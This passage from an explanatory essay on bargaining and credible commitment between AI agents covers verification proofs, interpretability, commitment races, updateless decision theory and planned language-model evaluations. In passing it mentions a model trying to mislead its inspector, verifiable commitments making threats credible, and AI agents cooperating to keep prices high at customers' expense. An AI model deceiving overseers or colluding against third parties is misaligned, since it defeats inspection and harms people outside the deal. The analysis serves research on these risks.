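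Partial proofs are weaker still. In the 70-billion-parameter test, only three of the five parts proved were chosen at random. If Alice tampered with a part that could only be checked by random selection, she would have about a 2% chance of being caught. A deposit would have to be over 50 times her possible gain to deter her.

The proof may also be about a slightly different model from the one Bob has studied. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the machine and the order of operations. Sable therefore converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Bob should inspect and test the converted version, because Alice's proofs apply to that version.

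Even a perfect proof covers only one input. It shows that the agreed model produced the demand, but not what the model would have done with a different input, or whether Alice described the situation to it truthfully. The proof also arrives after the demand. To turn it into a commitment, Alice and Bob can agree in advance that a demand counts only if a valid proof accompanies it. Alice then can't substitute another program within that negotiation, although she can still refuse to answer.

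In principle, Alice can also prove a property of her program while keeping the program secret. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in the 1980s that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any statement with a short, checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. But Alice first needs an ordinary proof of the property, for example that her program never demands more than 60. For large neural networks, such proofs are as hard to find as the proofs of unchanged behaviour discussed earlier.

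Other proofs concern how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs of training and reports timings for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Such proofs might help Alice show that she trained her agent as agreed, but not that the training gave it the intended policy.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network reaches its decisions. It could supply evidence that the other methods lack, for example about whether Bob's agent really cares about its surrogate goal. Leskelä, who draws on research up to 2020, distinguishes building models that are easier to understand from analysing finished ones. A single module for demands would be easier to understand, but in a capable agent it may be hard to separate fully from the rest.

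An inspector may also understand a model's past decisions without being able to predict its next one in a negotiation, especially if the model is trying to mislead the inspector. Leskelä notes that the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet its behaviour is still largely unexplained. Finding a mechanism that makes Alice's model demand 60 wouldn't rule out another that makes it demand 80 in rare cases. Interpretability may therefore raise Bob's confidence without giving him a guarantee for every input.

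Agents that can't read each other might jointly build a much more capable system to inspect them. Leskelä doubts that the extra deals would always justify the resources needed to build it. Using an intermediary takes fewer resources. If Alice and Carol share many components, and Carol and Bob have a long history together, Carol may be able to vouch for Alice and Bob to each other.

### Actions outside the program

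Inspecting a program doesn't show what else its owner has arranged. Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show that a certain program ran, but they don't rule out another program running at the same time. To rule that out, Bob could require Alice to use up her spare computing power on a task that is hard to do but easy to check. This works only if he knows how much she has.

Alice and Bob can avoid some of these problems by building a joint delegate where both can watch, so that neither has to take the other's word for what it contains. They still have to agree on its instructions and prevent either side from interfering with the result.

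Most of these methods need the other side's help, which makes them better suited to deals than to threats. Bob has good reason to check a proof that Alice will share the pie fairly, but he can refuse to look at a proof that she will punish him. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. A simple automatic device whose purpose is obvious at a glance can still make a destructive threat credible, though it is too crude for most agreements.

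## When revelation and commitment make conflict more likely

Two bargainers who can both bind themselves convincingly may do worse than two who can't. In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's. In the pie game, each then gets 20. Schelling's bargainers who sign by letter have the same problem. In a commitment race, agents hurry to commit before the others, at the risk of making incompatible commitments.

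### Delay and hurry

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100. Each locks in a demand for 60 at a random moment within one unit of time, unless they have already seen the other's commitment, in which case they settle for 40. Seeing a commitment takes time d, so if the two moments are less than d apart, both lock in 60 and they fight. The probability that the moments are at least d apart is (1 − d)², so the probability of a fight is 1 − (1 − d)², or 2d − d². If d is 0.1, that is 19%.

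Hurrying makes the delay matter more. The next table keeps d at 0.1 and squeezes both random moments into a shorter period.

| Period in which both lock in | Chance of a fight | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 44.3 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 39.2 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 27.5 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 20 |

Yet each player has a reason to hurry. If Bob locks in at a random moment during the unit of time and Alice locks in at the start, she averages 56 and he averages 38. Bob's best reply is to wait and take 40 if he expects her to do this, but to lock in first if he expects her to wait. The players therefore face another game of Chicken, this time over when to lock in.

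Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) is the best-known statement of the danger, which by his account people had been thinking about since at least 2009. It concerns "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a demand for 60 because 40 is more than the 20 it would get by refusing, even if the other player committed to 60 precisely to exploit it. Others can therefore gain by committing against consequentialists, which gives consequentialists a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo thought that building advanced AI and letting it modify itself might set off a race to commit. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, but added in 2020 that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

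### A model without equilibrium

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model of AI bargaining describes what agents might do before their policies are fixed. It divides the interaction at a time T, when each agent first knows the single program the other has committed to. After T, the agents report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. They then split the resource, or carry out what they said they would do if their demands are incompatible.

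Before T, an agent can do three things at any moment:

- **Commit.** It can fix its whole program or only restrict it, for example by ruling out any deal that gives it less than 50%. It can also hand its decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or publish an auditable specification that requires impartial bargaining. News of the commitment may take time to arrive.
- **Open or close an information channel.** The channel, perhaps a server that both sides trust, lets the agent learn whether the other has committed.
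- **Prepare.** It can think further, or develop the ability to make more complicated commitments.

A program can respond to the other program and to other facts, such as whether third parties are watching. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree.

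Most models of program games assume that players submit complete programs at the same time. In this model, players can commit in stages, and their abilities can change as they do so. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that there is no private information and that only two agents interact, so it leaves out reputation. It also leaves out the choices of the AI systems' developers.

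DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, or even that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. Suppose that in the pie game Alice must demand either 60 or 40 without seeing Bob's demand, and thinks he will also choose one of the two. She should demand 60 whenever she thinks he is more than 50% likely to choose 40. If Bob thinks the same about her, both demand 60 and fight, even though each responded sensibly to their beliefs. In an equilibrium, those beliefs would match what the other player does, but it is unclear how Alice would arrive at such beliefs. Bob's past deals may not be a reliable guide, since they may have involved lower stakes and he may have changed his mind about other bargainers since. Alice could find out what he will do by looking at his program, but she may not want to.

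### Refusing to look

DiGiovanni's explanation is that a commitment can't influence an agent that can't see it. Suppose Alice wants to use a program that demands 50, but can't yet prove that she will. If Bob expects her to watch what he does and adapt, he locks in 60 and she settles for 40. But if she can show him that she won't see his demand until she has fixed her own, locking in 60 would only lead to conflict, so he does better to ask for 50. The argument resembles Bagwell's point that a leader gains nothing from a commitment if the follower ignores what he sees.

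Alice's refusal works only if Bob can see it and does not refuse as well. He may close his channel before he learns that she has closed hers, and commit to demanding 60 because he believes she is watching. Or each may privately commit to demanding 55, thinking it a reasonable share. Each would have accepted 45 rather than fight, but neither learns of the other's demand in time.

Reading another player's program can also lead that player to demand more. Someone who reads the other's program before choosing their own probably means to adapt to it, so asking them for more can be profitable. Suppose a server stores Alice's program and records who has read it, and her program demands 70 from anyone who read it before committing. If Bob reads it, he gets 30. If he demands 50 without reading it, he gets 50 if her program demands no more than half from non-readers. If it demands more, they fight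 and he gets 20. He should refuse to read it if he thinks the chance that their demands are compatible is above 1/3, so he might knowingly accept almost a two-thirds chance of a fight.

### Demands that can be withdrawn

These agents can make conditional commitments, so each could demand 60 but back down if it finds that the other has locked in an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough to prevent conflict, because each agent may expect the other to exploit a demand it knows is revocable. In the table below, two players with revocable demands settle on an even split.

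| | Bob's demand is fixed | Bob's demand is revocable |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's demand is fixed** | 20, 20 | 60, 40 |
| **Alice's demand is revocable** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Alice does better with a fixed demand if Bob's is revocable, and with a revocable one if his is fixed. She should fix her demand if she thinks the chance that his is revocable is above 2/3. Revocable demands prevent fights when at least one player uses them, so they help players who are unsure of each other. They don't help when each player is confident that the other will make a revocable demand, because both will then fix their demands.

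Alice could instead make aggressive demands unprofitable. When her program faces a fixed demand of 60, it could accept it with a probability just under 3/4 and otherwise fight, much as Schelling scaled down threats. Bob would then average slightly less than the 50 he could get by asking for half.

| Bob's fixed demand | Alice gives way at most | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 97% of the time | 3% |
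| 55 | 86% | 14% |
| 60 | 75% | 25% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |

This policy works well for small disagreements. If Bob thinks that 55 is fair, they fight about one time in seven, whereas a flat refusal to go below 50 would cause a fight every time. But the policy discourages Bob from demanding more only if he knows about it before he commits. If he has already committed to demanding 60, Alice gets about 35 on average by following the policy and would get 40 by accepting his demand.

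The guaranteed minimum in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* is also meant to avoid rewarding aggression, though Finnveden's objection applies to its first version.

### Waiting before a commitment binds

Agents could also agree that commitments bind only after a waiting period, during which either side may withdraw. If the period is longer than d, Alice and Bob see each other's demands while they can still withdraw their own. In the illustration above, this would reduce the chance of a blind clash from 19% to zero.

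But once both have announced 60, each wants the other to withdraw, and each may hold out until the last moment. The rule also has to cover every commitment they can make. If Alice can sign a contract elsewhere that forbids her to withdraw, the two will race to sign such a contract first.

A player who waits alone takes a different risk, because the other may commit in the meantime. DiGiovanni points out that if agents have less reason to accept a safe Pareto improvement after somebody has moved first, committing to one too late would rule it out, just as a crude early demand might.

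An agent can also commit partially, by setting a minimum it will accept instead of an exact demand. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100. If each rules out accepting less than 45, both are protected against the worst deals, and they can still settle later on any split that gives Alice between 45 and 55. If each rules out accepting less than 55, no deal is possible. Setting a minimum early is therefore safer than choosing an exact demand only if the minimum is modest.

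The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence could avoid commitment races by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. In April 2025, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought a more modest proposal might work, a way to keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Alice's policy of usually giving way to small excesses has the same aim.

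### Does updatelessness end the race?

Updateless decision theory seems to offer a way out without any contract or deadline. An agent that follows it picks the policy with the best expected results given its initial beliefs, and keeps to that policy even when later evidence makes another action look better. An updateless Alice who learns that Bob has locked in 60 asks which policy for answering such demands would have been best from the start, rather than whether 40 is better than 20. If players like Bob can predict her policy, the best one may be to refuse any demand above 50, so that they never make one. She would then behave as though she had committed before everyone else, without needing to hurry.

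Whether Alice should refuse a demand for 60 depends on her initial beliefs about Bob. Suppose she assigns probability r to Bob responding to her policy, which means he asks for 50 if she would refuse 60. If he doesn't respond to her policy, he demands 60 whatever it is. Refusing is worth 50r + 20(1 − r) on average, and giving way is worth 40, so refusing is better if r is above 2/3. If Alice starts out 90% confident that Bob responds to her policy, she expects 47 from refusing.

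If Bob then turns out to have locked in 60, she fights and gets 20. She can see that her confidence was misplaced, but her policy already covered that case and required her to fight anyway. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value from its initial beliefs. It argues that such agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they keep acting on those beliefs and fail to coordinate more often. Two updateless agents with different initial beliefs can each be sure that the other will yield.

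Defenders of a policy of never giving in to threats reply that no rational agent would commit to threatening an agent known to have that policy. A comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's forum version of DiGiovanni's agenda, argues that this overlooks the hard case, in which Bob committed earlier, when he expected Alice to have some other policy.

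Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to be clever enough to reach an efficient agreement anyway. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that it is usually wise to assume such systems can do what looks impossible to people, but argues that this assumption need not hold here. The doubt seems reasonable, because however clever Alice is, her best policy depends on what Bob expected before he met her, and he has an interest in not adjusting to her. Even if both use the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently or start from different evidence. DiGiovanni treats the decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, so its timing matters, as it does for any other commitment.

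### Stronger threats and harm to outsiders

Methods that make promises believable can also make threats believable. In the earlier example, Alice threatens to spend 100 on attack ads unless Bob leaves a market worth 50 to her. If he doubts her and gives in only half the time, she expects to lose 25 by making the threat, so she doesn't make it. If she can prove that she will carry it out, and he then gives in 90% of the time, she expects to gain 35, so she makes the threat.

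Refusing to look at the proof protects Bob only if Alice learns of his refusal before she commits and if he can refuse at all. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether one agent can force another to verify a commitment.

Successful cooperation can still harm people outside the agreement. The shops that promised to match each other's prices avoided a price war, and their customers paid the monopoly price. If two sellers' programs read each other and cooperate, they can keep prices high in the same way without advertising a promise. A safe Pareto improvement protects only the players whose payoffs it includes. Suppose two gangs that would have fought over a neighbourhood hold a lottery for it instead. Both gangs are better off and the residents are spared the fighting, but the winning gang hasn't been weakened by a fight and can start collecting protection money from the residents.

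### Testing whether language models commit too hastily

The Center on Long-Term Risk began in 2026 to test whether language models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's agenda sets out the design. Some tests concern behaviour, such as whether a model recommends a commitment of this kind, including when the user asks for it, or fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable. Others concern reasoning:

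- whether a model that has read a definition can recognise a safe Pareto improvement;
- whether it rejects one because it is confused about the other side's incentives;
- whether it is overconfident about questions on which experts disagree;
- whether it commits in a high-stakes case without looking for relevant information, although it has the time and tools to do so.

The plan starts with multi-turn conversations and moves on to negotiations in which model agents delegate to subagents. Later stages would use richer environments, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether simple help, such as adding material on safe Pareto improvements to the prompt, improves the models' behaviour.

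Little has been published about the results of these evaluations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first evaluations but gives no failure rates, and says the group's very limited capacity is holding the work back. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow, next steps and a rough idea of what counts as an unambiguous failure, and invites collaborators to a private code repository. The Center's list of publications, *Research*, shows no later paper with evaluation results. The agenda reports anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of context. This evidence is too limited to show how often a model would lock in a reckless demand.

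Scoring such tests is also difficult, because committing early isn't always a mistake. In the illustration with random moments, Alice raised her average from 44.3 to 56 by committing at once. A model that did the same might have reasoned well about its own interests, yet it would lose points on a test that counted every early commitment as an error. DiGiovanni therefore looks for narrow failures that would be mistakes under any reasonable view of bargaining. He expects that these may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much they would reveal about future systems. He also warns that training models to avoid them could have large, harmful side effects on how the models bargain in general.
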